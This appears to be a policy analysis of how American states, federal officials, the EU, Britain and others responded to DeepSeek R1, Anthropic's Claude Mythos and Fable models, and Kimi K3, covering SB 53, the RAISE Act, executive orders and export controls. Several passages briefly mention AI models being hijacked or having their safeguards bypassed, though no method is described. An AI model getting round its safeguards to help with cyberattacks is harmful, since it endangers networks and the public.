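| December order | Followed two failed attempts in Congress | Lawsuits and funding threats against states | No visible direct role |

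In January, Mintz thought that DeepSeek's breakthrough might push the administration to finish the Action Plan early. The plan instead came out on 23 July, a day after its 180-day deadline. R1 may still have influenced some of its contents, such as its support for American open-weight models.

Preemption is the hardest item to judge. DeepSeek gave supporters of preemption a vivid example just as state legislatures were producing hundreds of bills, and no one can say how the campaign would have gone without it. But those bills gave companies reason enough to want preemption, and Thierer's change of mind about China did not change what he recommended. If R1 had been decisive, the best time to pass a moratorium would have been the first half of 2025. Congress rejected one then, and the White House acted on its own almost 11 months after the panic over R1.

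The evidence that R1 influenced CAISI is stronger, though still circumstantial. Witnesses asked for a body that could assess Chinese models, and the administration gave that job to an institute it might otherwise have closed. It may have kept the institute for other reasons, since large American developers also valued having a single federal partner for testing. CAISI has continued this work, evaluating DeepSeek's models in May 2026 and testing Kimi K3 that July. Its 2025 mandate allowed it to publish its findings about Chinese models but gave it no power to require American companies to submit their models.

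## American states, Europe and Asia after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 and a new president took office within a week of each other, so their effects cannot be fully separated in the federal record. Other governments offer a better comparison because they saw the same release and the same fall in share prices. Taboga reports that between 24 and 27 January 2025, a global index of technology shares fell 4.2% and an index of semiconductor shares fell 12.0%. If such a shock weakens safety rules by itself, rules should have weakened more or less everywhere.

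Governments moved in different directions after R1. In 2025 California and New York enacted the first American laws on the safety of frontier models. Virginia's governor vetoed a broader AI bill, and the European Commission abandoned one proposed AI law and asked to postpone parts of another. R1 may still have pushed every government slightly towards lighter rules, with its effect hidden by stronger local causes. Trump's return to office also affected every American ally in the same weeks. The drafts and the reasons governments gave therefore matter as much as the results.

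### California's second attempt

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, four months before the DeepSeek panic. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He agreed that the state needed safety rules and rejected the view that California had no role in national security matters. The message does not mention China, although opponents had used it as an argument against the bill. R1, a cheap model from a fairly small company, was close to the case Newsom had described.

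After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to lead a study of how to regulate frontier models. Meanwhile, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, tried again with SB 53. At first it did little more than protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* records no timely opposition to that early version, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. Wiener added the main duties on developers in July 2025, after the academics had reported.

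The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the July bill and the committee's amendments. In September the committee analysed the almost final text and listed what Wiener had given up since July.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the main duties | Developers of models trained with 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in annual revenue | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
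| Dangerous releases | Banned | Developer explains why it released the model | Developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the scope | A new state board | The attorney general | Only the legislature, with yearly advice from the technology department |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

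The final law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and, about every three months, send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from models they use only internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

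The July draft counted any theft of a model's weights as a critical incident, whereas the final law counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury. This is a serious narrowing, because the stolen model may have spread widely online by the time anyone is hurt. Another change broadened the law by lowering the threshold for catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July draft to 50.

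Wiener made the cuts to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told legislators that the cuts came out of negotiations with Newsom's administration and others. Neither account mentions competition with China. The largest retreat, replacing a power to stop releases with a duty to publish, came with the veto, before R1.

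California's rules clearly gained safety provisions between January and December 2025, but the work behind them began before R1's release. Newsom had ordered the study in September 2024, and Wiener had spent two years on the subject. The timing of Trump's revocation of Biden's order is also misleading, because it makes R1's release appear to have weakened safety regulation.

### DeepSeek as an argument for wider coverage

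R1 did influence the expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) list R1 among the world's frontier models and cite it as evidence that developers now need less computing power to reach a given level of performance. They also warn that a rule based on a developer's size could miss important companies, since DeepSeek had shown that a small one could build an influential and potentially risky model.

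Their argument about competition differed from the race argument. They reasoned that American technology sells abroad partly because buyers trust its quality, so a safety failure could damage trust in American AI just as other countries were choosing whose systems to adopt.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups repeated the warning about size in a joint letter, writing that DeepSeek proved small developers could be dangerous and that SB 53 was wrong to concentrate on large ones. Business lobbies rarely complain that a safety bill covers too few companies, but these groups had already raised the same objection to SB 1047, so DeepSeek only gave them a better example. The objection may also have been tactical, because a bill that put heavy duties on start-ups would have drawn more opposition.

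Legislators were not persuaded and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information and report incidents.

The model that caused the panic falls well below the law's other threshold too. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token of text. R1 uses 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained the underlying V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

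6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶, and the later reinforcement learning added comparatively little. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's newest models were still below the threshold, although CAISI had found them much easier to hijack than American ones. From 2027 the state's technology department will advise each year on whether to change the definitions, which could eventually bring such models within them.

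China hardly came up at the bill's last committee hearing, on 11 September. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, contains neither "China" nor "DeepSeek". Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, came closest to raising the subject when she asked about "nefarious actors from someplace in the world" with revenue under $500 million. Wiener conceded that someone could always go rogue. Joe Patterson asked how the law would reach companies outside California, and Wiener answered that it applied to anyone doing business in the state, so local companies would be at no disadvantage. His answer applies better to a company in Texas than to a Chinese laboratory that only posts its weights online.

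In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law, laboratories might feel growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. A rule that binds every competitor removes that pressure, but SB 53 can bind only the American companies that compete with one another, not their rivals in China.

The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly then passed it by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

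Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, justified the law by citing the experts' findings and the lack of national safety standards. The Office of the Governor of California (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, faulted the federal government for failing to act and boasted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state. Federal inaction, which was meant to free companies from rules, had thus become a reason for California to regulate them. Neither document mentions China or DeepSeek.

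### New York and the other states

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to write a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it set a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The legislature's version also banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have done.

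That version of the bill covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The drafters very likely had DeepSeek in mind, since it had reported a cost of about $5.6 million for V3 and OpenAI had accused it of distillation within days of the panic. If so, this is one of the few cases where R1 made a safety bill broader.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order threatening states over their AI laws. In return for her signature, legislators agreed to amendments that brought the text much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline. The wish to match California and heavy industry lobbying are enough to explain most of these changes, regardless of DeepSeek.

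Few states considered laws like these two. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 AI bills in the states that year, of which only a dozen, in nine states, dealt with AI safety in this sense. Another 33 were broad consumer protection bills, which made little progress. Colorado, the only state that had enacted such a law, postponed it. Its governor had expressed reservations openly when he signed it in May 2024, so doubts about the law predated R1.

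California dropped its requirement for outside safety audits, but Illinois passed one in 2026. The Illinois law was the first in the United States to require such audits, according to the California State Senate.

### Virginia's veto

Virginia is the best American example for the view that R1 weakened safety rules. Its HB 2094 would have put duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide important matters such as who gets a job or a loan. Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* says the bill was meant to protect residents from discrimination by algorithms. The bill was not specifically about frontier models, but it was still a safety provision.

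Supporters introduced Virginia's bill on high-risk AI on 7 January 2025. The House passed it on 4 February, eight days after the panic over DeepSeek R1, and the Senate followed on 19 February, according to FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025). The panic evidently didn't deter a majority of the state's legislators. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March, and the House let the veto stand on 2 April.

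On 11 February, Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin banned DeepSeek's AI from state devices and networks. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025) quotes him calling the AI "a threat to the security and safety" of Virginians. His order, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* (2025), gave employees and contractors until the next day to delete the app from government devices.

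Within six weeks, Virginia's governor restricted the rival's product and vetoed a bill that would have regulated domestic developers. He gave business reasons for the veto, although the sequence looks like redirection followed by weakening. *Governor's Veto* (Office of the Governor of Virginia) calls the bill's framework "burdensome" and stresses his record of helping start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had asked for a veto on the day the Senate voted, because it feared the cost of liability and impact assessments for smaller businesses and wanted the state to rely on existing law first. A pro-business Republican could have made the same decision without DeepSeek's release.

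New York's Democratic governor, Hochul, banned DeepSeek from state devices on 10 February, a day before Youngkin did. She later signed a safety bill, while he vetoed one. Both parties were alarmed by the Chinese app, but that alarm did not predict what a governor would do about American developers.

### Brussels had other reasons

The European Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a law it had proposed in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. It would not have required tests, but the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful.

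The Commission's official reason was "no foreseeable agreement" among governments and the European Parliament. The proposal had made little progress in more than two years. The EU had also updated its general product liability law in 2024 to cover software, so opponents could argue that a second law was unnecessary.

The wider mood in Brussels had changed before R1. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's weak competitiveness that criticised the weight of its digital rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, based her second-term agenda on it. She published her five-year economic strategy for acting on the report on 29 January 2025, only two days after DeepSeek's app caused the panic, which was too soon for the panic to have prompted it.

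American pressure is harder to rule out. Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI in a speech in Paris on the same day the Commission announced the withdrawal. The speech came too late to have caused it, but the new administration's hostility to European technology rules was already well known. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that Washington was behind the drive to simplify. An official in her position would deny it even if it were true, so the Draghi report's earlier date is better evidence that the drive did not come from Washington.

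Parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, fared differently. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as R1, began to apply on schedule on 2 August 2025. A code of practice published the month before advised developers on how to comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code recommends safety measures before release for both open and closed models because nobody can properly monitor an open-weight model afterwards. These duties would have been the obvious ones to delay if R1 had convinced European leaders that model safety was dispensable.

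The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and is therefore subject to its strictest rules, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, but R1's training still used only about a third of that amount. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, and the package would delay most of them until as late as December 2027. The Commission argued that companies couldn't comply without technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished. In July, dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and Draghi called for one in September.

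This did loosen the rules, but missing standards and lobbying by companies explain the choice better than R1 does. R1 may have contributed by adding to the sense that Europe was falling behind, but easing the rules for software that sorts job applications would be an unlikely first step for governments worried about losing to Chinese models.

### Paris and London

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the third in a series of AI summits that Britain had begun in 2023. France had named it the AI Action Summit in 2024 and planned to give investment and public benefit as much weight as safety. Many attendees had R1 in mind, but France had set that agenda before the model's release.

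Özcan and colleagues report that the final declaration had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. The declaration endorsed open-source AI for the public without addressing the particular risks of advanced open models. Some experts considered the summit a missed opportunity because it produced no common approach to the safety of such models. The two refusals had little to do with DeepSeek. Vance objected to regulation in general, and a British spokesperson said the text was vague on global governance and weak on national security.

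Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to focus on crime and national security, including the use of AI to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, and not on bias or free speech. The institute kept testing frontier models, and companies still took part voluntarily, so no safety provision changed. The timing suggests that the government wanted to please Washington at least as much as respond to Beijing. It had already set the direction of its AI policy in a growth plan dated 13 January, before R1's release.

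The delay of Britain's promised AI bill mattered more. Ministers had planned binding rules for the most powerful models, and in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues still expected a bill that year, but none appeared. Press reports in February 2025 had attributed the delay to a wish to stay in line with the Trump administration. If those reports were right, the delay resulted from the American election rather than from R1.

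### Which law each country used against DeepSeek

Several governments acted against DeepSeek itself much faster than they act on AI safety, relying on laws about personal data or government security.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. It had temporarily blocked ChatGPT on similar grounds in 2023, so it was not singling out a Chinese company.

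**South Korea.** DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in mid-February, after the privacy regulator found that it did not fully comply with Korean law. The regulator later concluded that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. South Korea had passed a general AI law in December 2024, a month before the panic. The law took effect on schedule in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

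On 4 February, Australia's Home Affairs department ordered all federal agencies, under the government's protective security rules, to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. It cited an unacceptable security risk. Private citizens could still use the app.

**Czech Republic.** In July the government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration after the national cybersecurity agency warned that Chinese law could compel the company to hand over data.

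None of these measures addressed the safety of AI models in general. The regulators did not ask whether R1 would help someone build a weapon, and none set a standard that a domestic model would also have to meet. Their orders applied to DeepSeek's own services. A government worried about model safety would have focused on R1's weights instead, because anyone could still download them and run the model on a private server, which sends no data to China but has the same weak safeguards.

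In the table, "absorption" includes safety provisions that were already heading for failure or delay.

| Place | What changed | Was the shock cited? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 became law in a narrower form than SB 1047 | By the expert study and trade groups, not by the governor | Absorption |
| New York | The RAISE Act became law after amendments | Probably, in the clause on distillation | Absorption, with a trace of strengthening |
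| Virginia | The governor vetoed HB 2094 | The stated reason was the burden on business | Probably absorption |
| Virginia and New York | Governors banned DeepSeek from state devices | Yes | Redirection |
| EU, liability | The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive | The stated reason was a lack of agreement | Absorption |
| EU, AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began on time, and the Commission proposed to delay those for high-risk uses | The stated reason for delay was missing standards | Absorption, perhaps with some weakening |
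| Paris summit | 64 signatories endorsed a declaration with little on advanced AI safety | Not in the declaration | Absorption |
| Britain | The government renamed its institute and delayed its AI bill | Not in the announcement of the new name | Absorption |
| Italy | The privacy authority stopped DeepSeek from processing Italians' data | DeepSeek was the target | Ordinary privacy enforcement |
| South Korea | DeepSeek suspended downloads for about two months | DeepSeek was the target | Ordinary privacy enforcement |
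| Australia | Federal agencies removed DeepSeek's products | DeepSeek was the target | Redirection |
| Czech Republic | The government banned DeepSeek from the state administration | DeepSeek was the target | Redirection |

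## The American response to Claude Mythos, a surprise from a domestic company

R1 frightened American politicians because a Chinese company had made it. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, frightened them at least as much, although Anthropic is American and the model, if anything, made the US lead over China look larger. According to the race model, a larger lead should have made safety rules easier to adopt. Over the next three months the Trump administration moved towards testing AI models before release, but it wavered and created almost no lasting legal duties.

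### Light rules in March, alarm in April

On 20 March, 18 days before Anthropic's announcement, the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, written by David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. It had four pages and 27 recommendations, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The recommendations were advice to Congress and had no legal force. The framework warned against vague standards and open-ended liability, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) note in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It left oversight to existing agencies and asked Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" or stood in the way of "global AI dominance", as quoted in Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint*.

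GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* points out that one passage went the other way, saying that federal agencies should have the "technical capacity" to understand frontier models and their implications for national security. That still falls far short of having agencies approve the models.

Anthropic limited Mythos to members of Project Glasswing because of its hacking ability. Three days after the announcement, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of large financial companies to warn them. On 17 April administration officials met Dario Amodei. The meeting was awkward because the administration had recently labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. GZERO Media reported that the government's main cyber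 defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), still had no access to the model that month, while some unauthorised users reportedly did.

The White House soon began to influence who could use Mythos. Anthropic wanted to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, but the White House opposed the plan on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described this intervention as a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable at hacking, yet officials scrutinised its distribution less closely.

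### More testing agreements

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do.

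Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of fast innovation without guardrails. It also built on earlier policy. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in August 2024, under Biden, and CAISI had since renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Taking part remained voluntary. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the new agreements from its website within a week. The link later led to CAISI's site.

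Officials were discussing stronger measures at the same time. One plan would have required the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reports that a source told Axios the plan was in the works before Mythos, so the model cannot have prompted everything that followed it. Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media and said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

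### The order that Trump cancelled

By the third week of May officials had an executive order ready. Most of it was about the government's own defences, such as securing federal networks and coordinating repairs to vulnerable software. The disputed part invited developers to give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) stresses how mild this was, since developers could decline and the draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

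The White House invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing ceremony set for the afternoon of 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours before, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He also said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

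Trump now argued for light rules because the United States was ahead, whereas politicians in 2025 had argued for them because China had nearly caught up. In the race model, however, a lead gives a country room to be cautious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made a similar point to GZERO Media in April, saying that Washington was in a position to regulate, or to hold back a model like Mythos, only while China was several months from having its own. The research group Epoch AI put the Chinese lag at about seven months, so by that reasoning May 2026 was a good time for testing.

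Trump may have had other reasons for not signing. Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March but still advised the White House, called him that morning without telling the staff. Sacks worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Kahn reports that Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and indicated that he would not oppose it. The Washington Post said that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the success of the campaign against the order to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

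OpenAI and Anthropic supported the voluntary review, while some companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said that Trump "just hates regulation", and Nextgov's sources said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Trump's remark about China is therefore good evidence of which argument he thought would sound best in public, but weaker evidence of what changed his mind.

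Days before the planned signing, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters asked him to go further and make testing mandatory. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, then published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block any that threatened national security.

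### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after cancelling the first. The revised order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The review has two steps. First, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A model that is dangerous only for another reason, such as its knowledge of biology, would not qualify. Second, the developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before any other trusted partner gets it. Officials may also help choose those partners. The public might wait longer than 30 days,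 because that period ends when the first partners receive the model.

The order says that nothing in this section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks pushed for this language and secured the shorter, voluntary review, while others wanted to make it compulsory. But the review was already voluntary in the leaked May draft, which also contained the bar on licensing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences between the versions. The final order cut the review from 90 days to 30 and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies had to consult.

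A 90-day hold would have used up about two-fifths of a seven-month lead, while a 30-day hold uses up about a seventh. The shorter hold also gives testers much less time, and there are few of them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) reports that CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. CISA's staff had fallen from 3,400 to 2,200 under Trump.

Agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August officials showed a draft to companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but said they would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). McGuire objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to govern such an important technology. The administration finalised the framework that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing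 AI models remains hidden*.

### Eighteen days without Fable

The most forceful intervention came while agencies were still writing the voluntary rules. On 12 June, shortly after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

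The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the finding as narrow. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without such a technique, and that recalling models on these grounds would halt new releases across the industry.

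Anthropic obeyed, and negotiations followed. In late June the department let a small group of American cybersecurity companies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restriction. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to restrict the models again.

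Legally, the restriction was directed at rival countries. The Commerce Department relied on its power over exports, and one of its two grounds was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On paper, Americans could keep using both models, which fits a concern about foreign spies much better than a concern about criminals in general.

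The details don't fit that reading well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Commerce used a rule about a short list of countries to shut out every foreign national, and notes that the department never explained which military uses the models made possible. A measure aimed at Beijing would not have needed to exclude British banks. The letter also had features of a safety provision, since it arose from a complaint about faulty safeguards and the conditions for lifting it concerned security practices at an American company.

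Some observers suspected a third motive, dislike of Anthropic, since the administration was still fighting the company in court over the "supply chain risk" label. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. But later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so the government's concern probably extended beyond Anthropic.

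On balance, the restriction was a short-lived safety measure imposed under a law aimed at foreign rivals. It bound a domestic developer, kept a product from domestic users and ended once the developer promised to take more care. The government used export controls because no statute let it stop the release of a dangerous model, while export controls let it send a company a private letter with immediate effect. This stretched export law, which had not traditionally covered the use of software over the internet. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 for that reason. Rozenshtein believes the restriction was the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

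Within a week, members of Congress asked about the precedent in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export control bureau, confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter. He also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary review (S&P Global, 2026). After that remark, a developer with a strong new model would take a considerable risk by declining the review.

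### Did Washington change its mind?

| Measure | What it asked of developers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023, revoked January 2025 | Report the results of their own safety tests | Yes |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Allow government tests before release | No |
| Draft order, cancelled 21 May | Up to 90 days' early access | No |
| Signed order, 2 June | Up to 30 days' early access | No |
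| Commerce letter, 12 June | Keep two models from all foreign nationals | Yes, for one company |
| Terms of 30 June | Deal with security risks and report malicious use | Agreed by one company, under threat of a new restriction |

Platformer, whose writer has a fiancé at Anthropic, argued in early May that a demonstrated danger had revived the kind of oversight the administration had abolished. It noted that Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A year later, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Vance was talking about balancing safety against innovation. By then Lutnick, who had complained in 2025 about regulation in the guise of national security, had cited national security to take a commercial model off the market. After the order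 of 2 June, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) also described a large change.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams, takes the opposite view, arguing that worry about Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. The main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies, and it was unclear whether any company would behave differently. Mehta and Williams see the delay and the shorter review as signs of how much influence technology executives had.

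Each reading is partly right. Platformer wrote before Trump cancelled the order, and it overstates the resemblance to Biden's policy, since only Biden's order was compulsory. CSIS judged only the order. The letter sent ten days later went well beyond Biden's order, which gave officials no way to withdraw a model. Officials had become much more willing to intervene, but not more willing to write general rules for doing so. By mid-June the government had improvised under pressure, as Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that it would without a settled process.

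The order did not strengthen any binding safety requirements for developers. The only binding measure lasted 18 days, though the commitments Anthropic made to get it lifted may last longer.

### The source of the surprise and the kind of fear

After R1, most federal bills targeted Chinese AI, and the only new law was the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek. After Mythos, officials argued about how long the government should test American models. The contrast suggests that redirection depends on a foreign product to act against. Banning a Chinese app would not have addressed Mythos, so people who wanted the government to act had to propose measures that affected American companies.

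R1 had also raised fears about share prices and national standing, whereas Mythos raised fears about banks, hospitals and the government's own networks. The threat to banks made Bessent, whose department is responsible for the financial system, a powerful advocate for testing. Chinese commentators had been similarly divided over Mythos, some fearing the technology and others fearing exclusion from it.

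Sacks used the race argument against strict rules both when China had nearly caught up and when an American company had pulled ahead, which suggests that his position depends little on the size of the gap. The argument was less successful this time. It led to a cancellation and then cut the voluntary review by 60 days, but the order still reached Trump's desk within two weeks.

This doesn't prove that domestic surprises favour safety rules, because Mythos and R1 differed in more than the nationality of their makers. Anthropic announced that its model was dangerous, whereas DeepSeek presented R1 as a cheap equal of an American product. In April 2026, congressional elections were also seven months away and voters were turning against data centres. The German Marshall Fund names the midterms alongside Mythos as a cause of the shift. Most Americans already wanted safety rules in January 2025,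 so public opinion can't be the whole explanation, but politicians usually pay more attention to it in an election year. ChatGPT was an earlier American surprise, and Biden signed his order within a year of its release, but the president had changed by the time of Mythos.

Distinguishing the two explanations would require a Chinese model that could hack as well as Mythos. If Washington responded with stricter testing at home, that would suggest the danger mattered more than the source, while a response limited to bans and chip controls would suggest the opposite. Kimi K3, released 100 days after the Mythos announcement, was a partial test at best because it was much weaker at hacking.

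## The American response to Kimi K3

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026, policymakers in Washington were already arguing about how closely the government should test American models. K3 gave opponents of testing their best example since DeepSeek's R1. It also divided the people who talked most about beating China, because some wanted to ban Chinese models while others wanted American companies to keep using them.

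### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which made it one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It won the front-end coding test run by the comparison site Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and finished above the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier weeks before. Moonshot gave customers access to K3 immediately but held back the weights until 27 July.

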